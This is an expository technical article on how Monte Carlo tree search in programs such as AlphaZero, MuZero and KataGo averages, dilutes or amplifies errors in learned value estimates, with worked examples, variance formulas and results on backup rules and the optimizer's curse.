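# How Monte Carlo tree search averages and amplifies errors in learned value estimates

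## How tree search uses a learned value estimate

Monte Carlo tree search is a method for choosing a move in a game, or an action in any problem where a program can work out what an action would lead to. Rémi Coulom introduced it for the game of Go in 2006. The program explores continuations of the current position one line at a time, records how well each first move has done, and spends most of its remaining effort on the moves that have done better. Early versions judged a line by playing it out to the end of the game with fast, partly random moves. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind published in 2017, and its successor AlphaZero instead use a neural network's estimate of the result. These estimates contain errors, and a search combines hundreds or thousands of estimates into one decision. Depending on how the errors are spread over the positions, that decision can be far more reliable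 than any single estimate, or it can depend on the worst ones.

The positions that can follow from the current one form a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each branch ends in a new position, or node, with branches of its own. In chess or Go the full tree is far too large to build, so a program grows a small part of it and uses a value network to judge the positions where it stopped. The value network takes a position and outputs the expected result, here on a scale from -1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A policy network takes the same position and outputs a probability for each legal move, which the search uses to decide where to look first. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, in which both are outputs ("heads") of a single network.

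With a value network in hand, a program could simply score the position after each legal move and play the best one. But that choice is only as good as the individual scores. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives the usual reason for looking further: a promising move may allow a strong reply, and a less obvious move may lead to better positions. Some lines also reach the end of the game, where the rules supply the exact result and no estimate is necessary. The gain can be very large. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move and at 3,055 without any search, on a scale where a gap of 200 points means winning three games in four. (The player without search took the policy head's most probable move, so the comparison does not isolate the value head.)

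### One simulation

The search repeats a loop, and each pass through it is called a simulation. A simulation counts as one visit to every node on its path. For each move a from a position s, the program stores four numbers: the visit count N(s,a), the sum W(s,a) of all values returned through that move, their mean Q(s,a), and the prior probability P(s,a) from the policy head.

A simulation starts at the root with selection. At each position the program takes the move with the highest value of

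Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where ΣN is the number of visits to all moves from s together and c is a constant. This is the PUCT rule. Its first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move collects visits of its own. The older UCT rule, which Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) set beside PUCT in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, has no prior:

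Q(s,a) + C √(log N(s) / N(s,a)),

with N(s) the visits to the position itself. An untried move has N(s,a) = 0 and so an infinite UCT bonus, which forces the search to try everything once. PUCT gives no such guarantee. With c = 1.1, the setting in the open-source Go program KataGo, a move with a prior of 1% has built up a bonus of only 0.31 after 800 visits to its rivals, and if those rivals look good enough the search never tries it at all.

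Selection continues down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. Expansion adds this position as a new node, sets N, W and Q to zero for each of its moves, and takes the priors from the policy head. The same run of the network produces the leaf evaluation v. If the game is over at the new position, the actual score replaces v.

In the backup step, the program goes back up the path and, for every move on it, adds 1 to N, adds v to W and recomputes Q = W/N. The sign of v changes at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes this as "using the appropriate sign for the active player". For example, a position worth 0.3 to White adds 0.3 to W for White's moves and -0.3 for Black's. This lets the search use the same maximising rule for both players.

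When the budget runs out (800 simulations per move for AlphaZero in training, 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero), the program chooses a move using the visit counts at the root. In match play it takes the most visited move, even if another move has a higher Q. A move can reach a high Q on one lucky evaluation, but it gets the most visits only if its Q stays high over many simulations. AlphaGo Zero also keeps the subtree below the move it plays, with all its statistics, so a bad evaluation in that subtree still affects the averages on the next turn.

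### Six simulations with one bad score

Suppose the root has two moves, A with a prior of 0.6 and B with a prior of 0.4, and let c = 1. The true value of a position is the average result when two strong players finish the game from it. The position after A is worth 0.05 to the root player. After B, the opponent has three replies, worth 0.10, 0 and -0.10 to the root player. A strong opponent picks the last one, so B is worth -0.10 and A is the better move. The network scores every position here correctly except the one right after B, which it scores at 0.80, a value error of 0.90.

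The numbers below are from the root player's perspective. After A or B it is the opponent's turn, so the network's raw output is -0.05 or -0.80, and the backup flips the sign. The policy head gives the three replies to B equal priors.

| Simulation | PUCT score of A | PUCT score of B | Move taken | Leaf value | N and Q of A afterwards | N and Q of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.05 | 1, 0.05 | 0, 0 |
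| 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | B | 0.80 | 1, 0.05 | 1, 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.08 | B | 0.10 | 1, 0.05 | 2, 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | B | 0 | 1, 0.05 | 3, 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | A | 0.05 | 2, 0.05 | 3, 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.52 | B | -0.10 | 2, 0.05 | 4, 0.20 |

In the first simulation ΣN is zero, so both bonuses are zero and the program breaks the tie by choosing A, which has the higher prior. It chooses B in the second because A's bonus has halved. B's score of 0.80 then leads the program to choose B again in the third and fourth simulations, although each of them finds a reply that is worth much less. After six simulations B has four visits and A has two, so a program that stopped here would play B, the worse move. With a correct score of -0.10 for B, the same rule gives A four visits and B two.

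The extra visits to B also reduce the error in its mean, which falls from 0.80 to 0.20 by the sixth simulation. This happens because the search averages the bad score with the scores of other positions, without ever re-examining the bad score itself. The seventh and eighth simulations both go to A, leaving A and B with four visits each.

Results like these depend slightly on the value a program assigns to a move it has not tried. The example uses zero, as AlphaGo Zero does. KataGo, introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), instead uses the parent's average minus 0.2 times the square root of the total prior of the moves already tried. This penalty makes the search slower to try new moves.

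If a leaf is underrated, by contrast, the search may stop visiting it, so no later visits dilute the error. Wu noticed in informal tests that a good but unexpected move could get a negative first evaluation and then stay undiscovered. During training games, KataGo therefore forces a minimum of √(2 P ΣN) visits on any root move it has tried at least once. For a move with a prior of 5%, that is nine visits out of 800.

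### How self-play trains the network

The network learns from games that the program plays against itself, with a search before every move. Each position in such a game supplies two training targets. The policy head learns to reproduce the search's visit counts at the root: the target probability of a move is proportional to N^(1/τ), where the temperature τ controls how sharply the target favours the most visited move. The value head learns to predict z, the final result of the game. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, training minimises

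(z - v)² - π·log p + λ‖θ‖²,

where π is the vector of search probabilities, p is the policy head's output, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The improved network then guides the next round of searches. The first AlphaGo Zero run went through 4.9 million games this way in about three days, starting from random play.

The policy and value targets differ greatly in quality. In the pseudocode in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), the policy target is ready as soon as a search ends, while the value target has to wait for the end of the game. The value target is also a single noisy win or loss shared by every position in that game. KataGo's main run produced about 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games, so an average of about 57 positions shared each label. Wu points out that if a player loses mainly because it misjudged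 one region of the board, the result alone gives the network no indication of which region that was. KataGo therefore also trains its network to predict who will own each point of the board at the end.

Training on search results can therefore pass the search's mistakes to the network. In the example above, the visit counts of four to two would become a policy target of 67% for B, up from the prior of 40%, and the next search from that position would start with a higher prior on the worse move. The value target counteracts this, because training lowers the score of 0.80 if the program plays B and keeps losing. But this correction reaches only the kinds of positions that occur in self-play, which is one reason these programs add random noise to the root priors in training. AlphaGo Zero mixes in 25% noise, and for the first 30 moves of a game it picks each move at random in proportion to the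 visit counts.

Because z comes from the program's own games, the value head learns the expected result under the program's own play, which can differ from the value under perfect play. For example, a position that perfect players would draw may have an expected result of 0.4 if the program, playing both sides, usually makes mistakes with the weaker one. Whether 0.4 is an error depends on which value is treated as the true one, so a claim about value error is incomplete unless it specifies which.

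### Search inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to compute the exact position each move leads to. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaces the rules inside the tree with a learned model in three parts. A representation function turns the observed board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move and outputs the next hidden state and an immediate reward. A prediction function computes the policy and value from a hidden state. The loop of selection, expansion and backup is nearly the same as AlphaZero's. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) restates MuZero's backup as a running average, (N·Q + G)/(N + 1), where G is the discounted reward along the path plus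 the value at the leaf.

The change adds new sources of error. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root, and below it relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves almost no probability. AlphaZero's search stops at a checkmate and backs up the true result, but MuZero's search uses the network's value even there and can continue past the end of the game. So every value it averages is an estimate, and in deeper nodes it is an estimate for a state that is itself the output of several successive predictions. In video games, where episodes are long, Schrittwieser and colleagues also use search results in the value target, which adds the rewards of the next n steps to the search's own value estimate for the state reached there.

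In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet it kept pace with a search that used the real rules even at up to 10 seconds per move. On the 57 Atari video games, scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations and then fell slightly with more search. Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed the difference to a model that was presumably less accurate in Atari, but they did not test that explanation separately.

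### Random, systematic and shared error

Before AlphaGo Zero, Go programs scored a leaf at least partly with rollouts, which are quick games played to the end from that position. Rollouts are random, so two from the same position can end differently, and the average of many converges to the expected result of that style of play. A trained value network is a fixed function. If it gives a position 0.80 when the true value is -0.10, averaging repeated evaluations of that position still gives 0.80.

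This makes the term "random error" ambiguous. *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (2026), which describes a program that uses tree search to operate graphical interfaces, divides the error of a learned value model into noise in the training targets, which shrinks as more samples go into each target, and learning error, which comes from limited training data and imperfect optimisation. Chance affects both during training, but afterwards both are fixed in the weights. Random error in a trained network can therefore only mean errors that vary from position to position without a pattern, some too high and some too low, and average to about zero over many different positions.

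Error is systematic when the network misjudges a recognisable class of positions in the same direction. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) compared the value estimates of AlphaZero-style networks with the true values of small solved games. As one would expect, the errors were largest for positions seldom or never visited in training. The value head also gave different values to mirrored or rotated versions of the same position, which should have identical values.

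AlphaGo Zero partly remedies that inconsistency by rotating or reflecting the board at random before each leaf evaluation, so one position can receive up to eight different scores. This varies the part of the error that depends on orientation, but a misjudgement common to all eight versions remains. AlphaGo Zero also evaluates each leaf only once within a search. AlphaZero dropped the technique because chess and shogi lack these symmetries.

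For a search, the most important property of an error is how far it extends through the tree. A second visit to B in the example scores a reply to B, not B again. The reply has its own error, and the average of B improves only if the errors differ. An error is shared when many positions in the same subtree have it. A network that wrongly evaluates a group of stones in Go as safe will probably make the same mistake in every line where that group stays on the board. A network may misjudge an exchange of pieces in chess just as systematically, but that error disappears from the tree two moves later, when the capture is complete.

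Tamassia and Böhmer describe an extreme case. They train an agent in a small maze, then move the openings in the walls, so the network's values still increase towards a gap that no longer exists. When the agent walks into the wall, it stays where it is, but the search tree still gains a new node. That node contains the same state, so the network returns the same inflated score. In their setting, only discounting lowers the average, and because the backup reduces more distant rewards only slightly, it takes many visits to make a visible difference.

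The same thing happens in the two-move example if the network overrates the three replies to B, and the positions below them, by the same 0.90. The replies then score 1.00, 0.90 and 0.80. Simulations two through six all go to B, B's mean never falls below 0.80, and A gets no visits after its first.

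## What averaging does to errors in the leaves

Under mean backup, the Q of a move is the plain average of all the leaf evaluations that the search has collected below it. Suppose N simulations have passed through move a and ended at the positions s₁ to s_N. Let v(sᵢ) be the network's score for a leaf, V(sᵢ) the leaf's true value under perfect play, and V(a) the true value of the move, all from the root player's side. The error of the average then has two parts:

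Q(a) − V(a) = (1/N) Σ [v(sᵢ) − V(sᵢ)] + (1/N) Σ [V(sᵢ) − V(a)].

The first sum is the average value error of the leaves. The second would remain even with a perfect network, because it depends only on which leaves the search visited. A leaf reached by best play from both sides has the same true value as the move being evaluated, so it adds nothing to the second sum. A leaf is worth more than that move to the root player if the opponent chose an inferior reply, and less if the root player chose an inferior move.

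The six-simulation example above has both parts of the error. After four visits, move B had a Q of 0.20 and a true value of -0.10, an error of 0.30. The one bad score accounts for 0.90/4 = 0.225 of this. The other 0.075 comes from the visits to replies worth 0.10 and 0, which a strong opponent would not play.

This distortion shrinks as the search concentrates on the best moves. In *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024), Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues write the value of a position as the average of its moves' values, each weighted by its share of the visits, so rarely visited moves have little effect. If the best reply to B had 90% of the visits and the rest went to replies averaging 0.05, the distortion would be only 0.015. In a problem with a single decision-maker, inferior moves can only lower the average, so it lies below the true value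 until the search has concentrated on the best moves. With two players, the distortions alternate in sign from level to level and partly cancel.

The distortion from averaging can lead a search to the wrong place even when the evaluations have no systematic error. In *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017) used UCT to look for the maximum of a function on the interval from 0 to 1. Each action halved the current interval, and each simulation ended in a win with a probability equal to the function's value at the point it reached, so the evaluations were noisy but right on average. The function oscillated rapidly between 0.5 and 1 in the left half and varied more slowly in the right half, where it never exceeded 0.85. Points on the left averaged about 0.82, less than the area around the best peak on the right, so averaging favoured the right half although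 the maximum was on the left. After 50,000 simulations, UCT's answers scored 0.67 on average, worse than if it had stayed at a peak on the right. James and colleagues suggest that the search switched sides late and then had too few visits on the left to locate a peak there.

### Why correlated errors survive averaging

Suppose the leaf errors have a standard deviation of σ and every pair of them has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by N²:

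σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The second term vanishes as N grows, but the first doesn't. With σ = 0.2 and N = 800, the average has a standard deviation of 0.007 if the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 0.11 if ρ = 0.3. Averaging just three independent leaves would do about as well as the latter. At ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation is already down to 0.12 after ten visits, so the remaining 790 barely reduce it. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives 0.021, three times the figure for independent errors. Using a single ρ is a simplification, because neighbouring positions in a real tree have more in common than distant ones. A bias common to all positions would add further error.

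Independent random playouts avoid this problem. The error in their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N playouts, and Coulom estimates in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that a precision of 0.01 requires about 10,000 playouts. The same rule holds for a value network only if its errors are nearly uncorrelated across the subtree.

Silver and colleagues' explanation of why AlphaZero averages relies on errors being weakly correlated. They expect a neural network to make spurious errors, which "tend to cancel out" over a large subtree, whereas alpha-beta search (the pruned form of minimax that conventional chess engines use) carries the largest errors up to the root. AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish while searching 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, and it gained more from extra thinking time. These results fit the explanation but don't show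 that averaging was responsible, because the two programs also had different evaluators and the matches did not include an alpha-beta search using AlphaZero's network.

A correlated error also does less harm if the competing moves share it. A search has to rank moves, and an error that raises every Q by the same amount leaves the ranking alone. If the leaf errors of two moves have a correlation of ρ′ with each other, and each move has N visits, the variance of the difference between their averages is

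2σ²(ρ − ρ′ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With σ = 0.2, N = 800 and ρ = 0.3 as before, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.155 if ρ′ = 0, but only 0.008 if ρ′ = 0.3.

Go has examples of both cases. A seki is a local stand-off in which neither player can capture the other's stones without losing their own. *A mysterious corner*, a forum discussion of KataGo, describes unusual sekis that shift the program's estimated chance of winning by a few percentage points, and in rare cases by as much as 10. The shift is a one-time bias that applies to any position containing the seki, so KataGo's judgement of the rest of the board remains usable. But if a move creates or resolves the seki, the bias differs between that move and its alternatives, so the full error enters the comparison. The same applies to groups of stones that loop around and connect to themselves. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports a suggestion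 by Wu that Go programs struggle to judge the status of these groups.

### Averages compared with maxima

Max backup gives a position the value of its highest-scored child. Suppose the root player has 100 continuations, and the network scores 99 of them correctly at 0.1 and the last wrongly at 0.9. Averaging one visit to each gives 0.108, so the mistake barely changes the result, whereas max backup would return 0.9.

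Averaging is at a disadvantage when the surprising score is the correct one. Say a move has averaged 0.6 over 100 visits when the search discovers a reply that refutes it, with a value of -0.8. A rival move stands at 0.1. If all further visits to the first move run into the refutation, its average after k of them is (60 − 0.8k)/(100 + k), which drops below 0.1 only at k = 56. Minimax would switch at once. The delay also grows with the visits already spent: after 10,000 visits at 0.6, the same refutation needs 5,556 more. And because AlphaZero plays the most visited move, the rival still has to catch up in visits. If it had 20 when the first move reached 156, it needs another 137 to take the lead. (The exploration bonus would send the rival some of these visits earlier.)

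In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), Coulom measured this trade-off with the Go program Crazy Stone. The program searched 1,500 positions from self-play on a 9×9 board, using 2¹⁹ simulations for each, and Coulom recorded the value estimates that several backup rules gave during the search. Each simulation was a random playout, valued by its final score in points. The table gives each rule's root-mean-square error, with its average error in brackets.

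| Simulations | Mean backup | Max backup | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.44 (-3.32) | 41.70 (+37.00) | 5.29 (-1.43) |
| 512 | 7.56 (-5.84) | 14.90 (+12.70) | 4.08 (-1.70) |
| 2,048 | 4.38 (-3.15) | 6.72 (+5.37) | 2.63 (+0.77) |
| 8,192 | 2.23 (-0.62) | 2.78 (+1.47) | 1.85 (+0.32) |
| 32,768 | 2.15 (-0.52) | 2.19 (+0.10) | 1.93 (-0.02) |
| 65,536 | 2.03 (-0.50) | 1.83 (+0.23) | 1.70 (+0.01) |
| 262,144 | 1.85 (-0.58) | 1.49 (+0.25) | 1.39 (-0.02) |

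The mean underestimates a position's value, while the maximum overestimates it because, with few simulations, the move with the highest estimate has often just had lucky results. Max backup does not become more accurate than the mean until somewhere between 32,768 and 65,536 simulations. The mean's average error levels off at around half a point, as expected if a steady share of visits keeps going to inferior moves.

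Coulom's Mix rule combines the mean with the value of the most-searched move, which is usually also the best one. On a 9×9 board, the mean normally counts as much as 162 simulations of that move. Above 1,296 total simulations, the mean's weight grows with the total, so the mean still has about 11% of the weight even when one move gets nearly all the visits.

These figures are seriously limited because the "true" value in each row is Mix's own estimate after twice as many simulations. This favours Mix and hides any consistent error in the playouts, since the reference value contains the same error. The crossover point also doesn't transfer to AlphaZero, because one network evaluation is much less noisy than the score of one random game.

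A second comparison from the same year used exact results. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, the paper that introduced UCT, Kocsis and Szepesvári built random game trees in which each move has a hidden value and the sum of the values along a path decides who wins. They compared plain Monte Carlo search, which picks moves uniformly and averages the results, with a version that used minimax backup. The minimax version chose the wrong move more often at the search lengths they tested. It would eventually have found the right move, whereas plain averaging levelled off at a substantial failure rate. UCT, which also averages but directs more visits to moves that look promising, did better than plain averaging even in small searches.

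Max backup has another problem when a tree's depth is uneven. In *Minimax, noisy evaluations, PUCT*, a post on a chess-programming forum, Jones considered a tree with two moves per position, true values of zero everywhere and independent standard normal noise in the leaves. The median minimax value is 0.545 with one level of search, 0.103 with two and 0.46 with three, and it settles near 0.30. PUCT searches some lines much deeper than others, so max backup would compare values offset by different amounts. Jones wondered whether this was partly why DeepMind chose the mean, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

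### When the errors direct the visits

The variance formula treats the visits as fixed in advance, but a search picks its next leaf using the scores it already has. This biases the averages, and the direction of the bias depends on where the errors come from.

With fresh noise, the bias is downward. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves this for any procedure that repeatedly chooses which of several options to sample, under two conditions. First, raising an option's average, with everything else equal, never makes the procedure stop choosing it. Second, when the procedure passes over an option, that option's past results do not affect the choice among the others. With only two options, the first condition is enough. Under these conditions, the expected value of each option's average is at or below its true mean, with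 equality only if the option's results do not affect how often it is sampled.

Their smallest example has two options that each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability. The procedure samples each once, then takes a third sample from the one that did better, or from the first option if they tie. If the first option starts with a 1, it always gets the extra sample, and its expected average falls to 0.75. If it starts with a 0, it is sampled again only when the second option also pays 0, which raises its expected average to 0.25. Otherwise its average stays at 0. Overall, its expected average is 0.4375, although its true mean is 0.5. The average is biased low because an option that starts badly is less likely to be sampled again, so a low first result is corrected less often than a high one.

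Nie and colleagues also simulated three options with means of 2, 1.5 and 1. Under lil' UCB, which, like UCT, adds a bonus for rarely sampled options, the best option's bias soon disappeared. Only the inferior options stayed underrated, which does little harm to the choice. Under a greedy rule without a bonus, even the best option kept a negative bias.

The theorem applies only to independent samples with an unchanging mean. A search that uses a value network doesn't draw such samples, because each visit to a move scores a different position, and the search selects which one. Unlucky starts still happen. Wu observed, for example, that a good move with a bad first score can stay undiscovered. But below a move that keeps getting visits, the search tends to select continuations that the network rates highly, which raises the move's average.

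In the example of the 100 continuations, the mean is 0.108 after one visit to each, and the search now favours the continuation scored at 0.9. If the network correctly scores the positions below it at 0.1, another 100 visits there bring the mean to 0.104, and the effect of the mistake shrinks. If the network makes the same mistake in all of those positions, the mean rises to 0.504 and keeps climbing towards 0.9, the value that max backup gave immediately. On the opponent's turns, the search instead favours positions that the network underrates from the root player's side. The two effects can offset each other, but they match only by chance.

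Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT with a faulty evaluator in the favourable case, where errors in different states are independent. The task was to sail a boat across a grid under changing winds at the lowest cost. To make the evaluator, they computed the true cost from every state and multiplied each by its own random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which stayed the same for the whole run. On grids of up to 40×40, UCT needed fewer samples than two competing planners to bring its average decision error below 0.1. The experiment did not include errors shared by neighbouring states. The search ran longer simulations from states it had visited often, so it depended less on the evaluator as it went on.

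### What the convergence theorems assume

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong action goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. After n simulations, the bias of the average at the root is of order log(n)/n. The theorem covers problems that end after at most D steps and have rewards between 0 and 1, and it assumes that the exploration bonus is multiplied by D. The proof starts at the last level of the tree, where each action returns independent samples of its real reward, and works upwards. At higher levels the payoffs drift as the search below improves, so Kocsis and Szepesvári also had to show that the averages of these payoffs stay close to their expected values.

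In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out a gap in that step. It assumes a form of independence between successive payoffs that a tree search doesn't have, and earlier results on simpler problems suggest that averages stray from their expected values more often than the proof allows. They repaired the result by replacing UCT's logarithmic bonus with one proportional to t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), where t is the number of visits to the position and s the number of visits to the move. They note its resemblance to AlphaGo Zero's bonus, which is also a ratio of powers, of the form t^(1/2)/s. But their theorem does not cover AlphaGo Zero's rule, because it allows an exponent of at most 1/2 on s.

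Their version includes an imperfect evaluator explicitly. The search goes to a fixed depth H and scores the states there with an evaluator whose largest error on any state is ε₀. For a single decision-maker, deterministic moves and a discount factor γ below 1, the expected root estimate after n simulations differs from the true value by at most

γ^H ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)).

Only the second term depends on the number of simulations. The first shrinks with deeper search, and only because discounting reduces the weight of distant states. With γ = 0.99 and a depth of 10, the guarantee still allows 90% of the evaluator's largest error. A real search may do much better than this worst-case bound, but more simulations at the same depth cannot lower the bound below that level. Shah and colleagues can still use the bound to prove that training on search results works in their setting. Each round of search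 reduces the largest possible error, and a new evaluator fitted to the results carries this reduction into the next round. Board games have no discounting and fall outside the theorem. In these games, a minimax search to a fixed depth can return an error as large as the evaluator's largest.

UCT can take extremely long to converge even when every reward is exact. Coquelin and Munos (2007) showed this in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* by constructing a tree in which the player can stop at each step and collect a reward, or continue. With a depth of 20, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end gives 1. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the proof and extended the result to AlphaZero's PUCT rule.

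Until a simulation reaches the end, every reward the search finds by continuing is below 0.95, so the average of the correct first move stays below that of the wrong one. Only the exploration bonus can make the search continue, and it must do so at every level. If a position has had m visits by the time a simulation first reaches the end, the position one step before it must have had at least (m/(cD))² visits, where c is the exploration constant times the prior. Because this squaring repeats at each level, PUCT with equal priors and an exploration constant of 4 needs more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations to first reach the reward of 1, in a tree with about a million leaves. UCT needs even more because its logarithmic bonus grows more slowly. A policy network that gave continuing a higher prior would reduce the number of simulations needed.

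Real games are rarely that hard for UCT. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), object that results about exponential convergence times do not explain why UCT plays Go well with the few simulations a real game allows. In the random game trees of Kocsis and Szepesvári, with B moves per position and a depth of D, UCT needed roughly B^(D/2) simulations to find the right move, about the same as alpha-beta search. Even this is out of reach in a full game. If the relation held for chess, with about 35 moves per position and 80 moves by the two players together, UCT would need around 10⁶² simulations.

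AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move in training. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and 30 replies to each, that is too few to try all 900 pairs of moves once. In the opening and middlegame, the search therefore averages almost entirely network estimates of positions far from the end of the game, whereas the original theorem assumes real rewards. If the search settles on one line, that line is the best according to the network's estimates at the depth the search reached. The convergence theorems don't guarantee that the network's estimates of the positions at the end of that line are accurate.

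## Why the best-looking move tends to be overrated

A program that picks the move with the highest estimated value is more likely to pick an overestimated move than an underestimated one. On average, the chosen move is therefore worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates as a whole are neither too high nor too low. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect for business decisions, where a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate.

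Suppose that each option i has a true value V(i) and an estimate v(i). The estimates are unbiased, meaning that the average of v(i) over many repetitions of the analysis would equal V(i). Let j be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is really the best. Then

v(j) − V(j) ≥ v(j) − V(b) ≥ v(b) − V(b).

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right one because no estimate is higher than v(j). The last expression averages to zero, since the estimate of b is unbiased and which option is b doesn't depend on the estimates. So the first expression, the disappointment, averages to zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof along with Smith and Winkler's examples. The proof works for error distributions of any shape, whether or not the errors are independent.

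The best-looking option tends to be more overrated when there are more options. If all of them are worth zero and the estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest of three estimates averages 0.85 and the highest of ten averages 1.54. For thirty options, about the number of legal moves in a chess position, *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an average of about 2. A value network whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 would then overrate the best-looking of thirty equally good moves by about 0.4 on average.

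Equal options are the extreme case. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. The table uses the disappointment figures from their 2007 correction, because those in the 2006 paper were wrong (0.22 instead of 0.54 at Δ = 1, for example). The last column is Δ times the chance of a wrong choice. This is a lower limit on the average loss in true value, because the worst option is 2Δ below the best.

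| Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option | Average loss from wrong choices, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The chosen option is overestimated most when all the options are equally good, but then no choice is worse than another. Choosing by the estimates does more harm when the options differ moderately, because the errors can still change their order and the wrong choice is noticeably worse. An inflated estimate and a bad decision are therefore separate problems. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomised experiments, finds that the best statistical correction depends on which of the two a decision-maker wants to reduce.

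The disappointment is smaller when the options' errors are positively correlated. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the higher estimate exceeds the truth by half that amount on average. If the two errors are always the same, the average excess is zero. For normal errors with a correlation of ρ′ between every pair, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ′), so ρ′ = 0.3 lowers the figure for ten options from 1.54 to 1.29.

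### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true value before the analysis. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the error is normal with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

m + (v − m) τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This correction moves every estimate towards m, and moves noisier estimates further. Suppose m = 0 and τ = 0.2, and a program scores one move at 0.30 with σ = 0.1 and another at 0.40 with σ = 0.2. The corrected values are 0.24 and 0.20, so the first move now ranks higher. If every move had the same prior and the same σ, the correction would lower the top estimate without changing the choice.

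The corrected estimate is the average true value over all cases in which the analysis would have produced that result. Choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate therefore does not lead to disappointment on average, if the prior and the error distribution are right. Ben-Haim objects that a decision-maker often has no good way of knowing either distribution.

A value network trained on squared error does some of this shrinking by itself. If it cannot distinguish between the positions in a group, it minimises its error by giving each one the group's average result. But training fits the amount of shrinkage only to the positions in the training games. In positions unlike those, the network's scores may be less reliable without being any closer to the average.

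### The same bias in reinforcement learning

Q-learning is a method for learning the value of each action from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, the program moves its estimate Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this maximum turns errors with an average of zero into overestimation. If the errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, and all n actions are equally good, the learning target is too high by

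γε (n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average. With five actions, that is two-thirds of ε before discounting.

An overestimated target also feeds into later targets. Thrun and Schwartz analysed a worst case in which a path has 60 steps, with five actions per step and a reward of 1 at the end. Q-learning can find the best path in this case only if errors are below about 0.0094. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal, and it failed completely when the discount factor was 0.98 or more. With one kind of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1. Thrun and Schwartz expected less overestimation in games because a position often has only a few good moves.

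*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed separating the choice of an action from its valuation. The method splits the samples for each option into two independent sets. It chooses the option with the highest average in the first set and values it by its average in the second. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the second estimate is unbiased for the chosen option. But that option may not be the best one, and van Hasselt proves that the expected estimate is at or below the true maximum. If all options are equally good, the estimate is right on average. The learning algorithm keeps two value functions and uses each to value the actions that look best in the other.

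In a tree search, a second network could evaluate the moves that the first one selects, but this would remove only the errors that the networks don't share. Two networks trained on the same self-play games could easily misjudge the same groups of stones.

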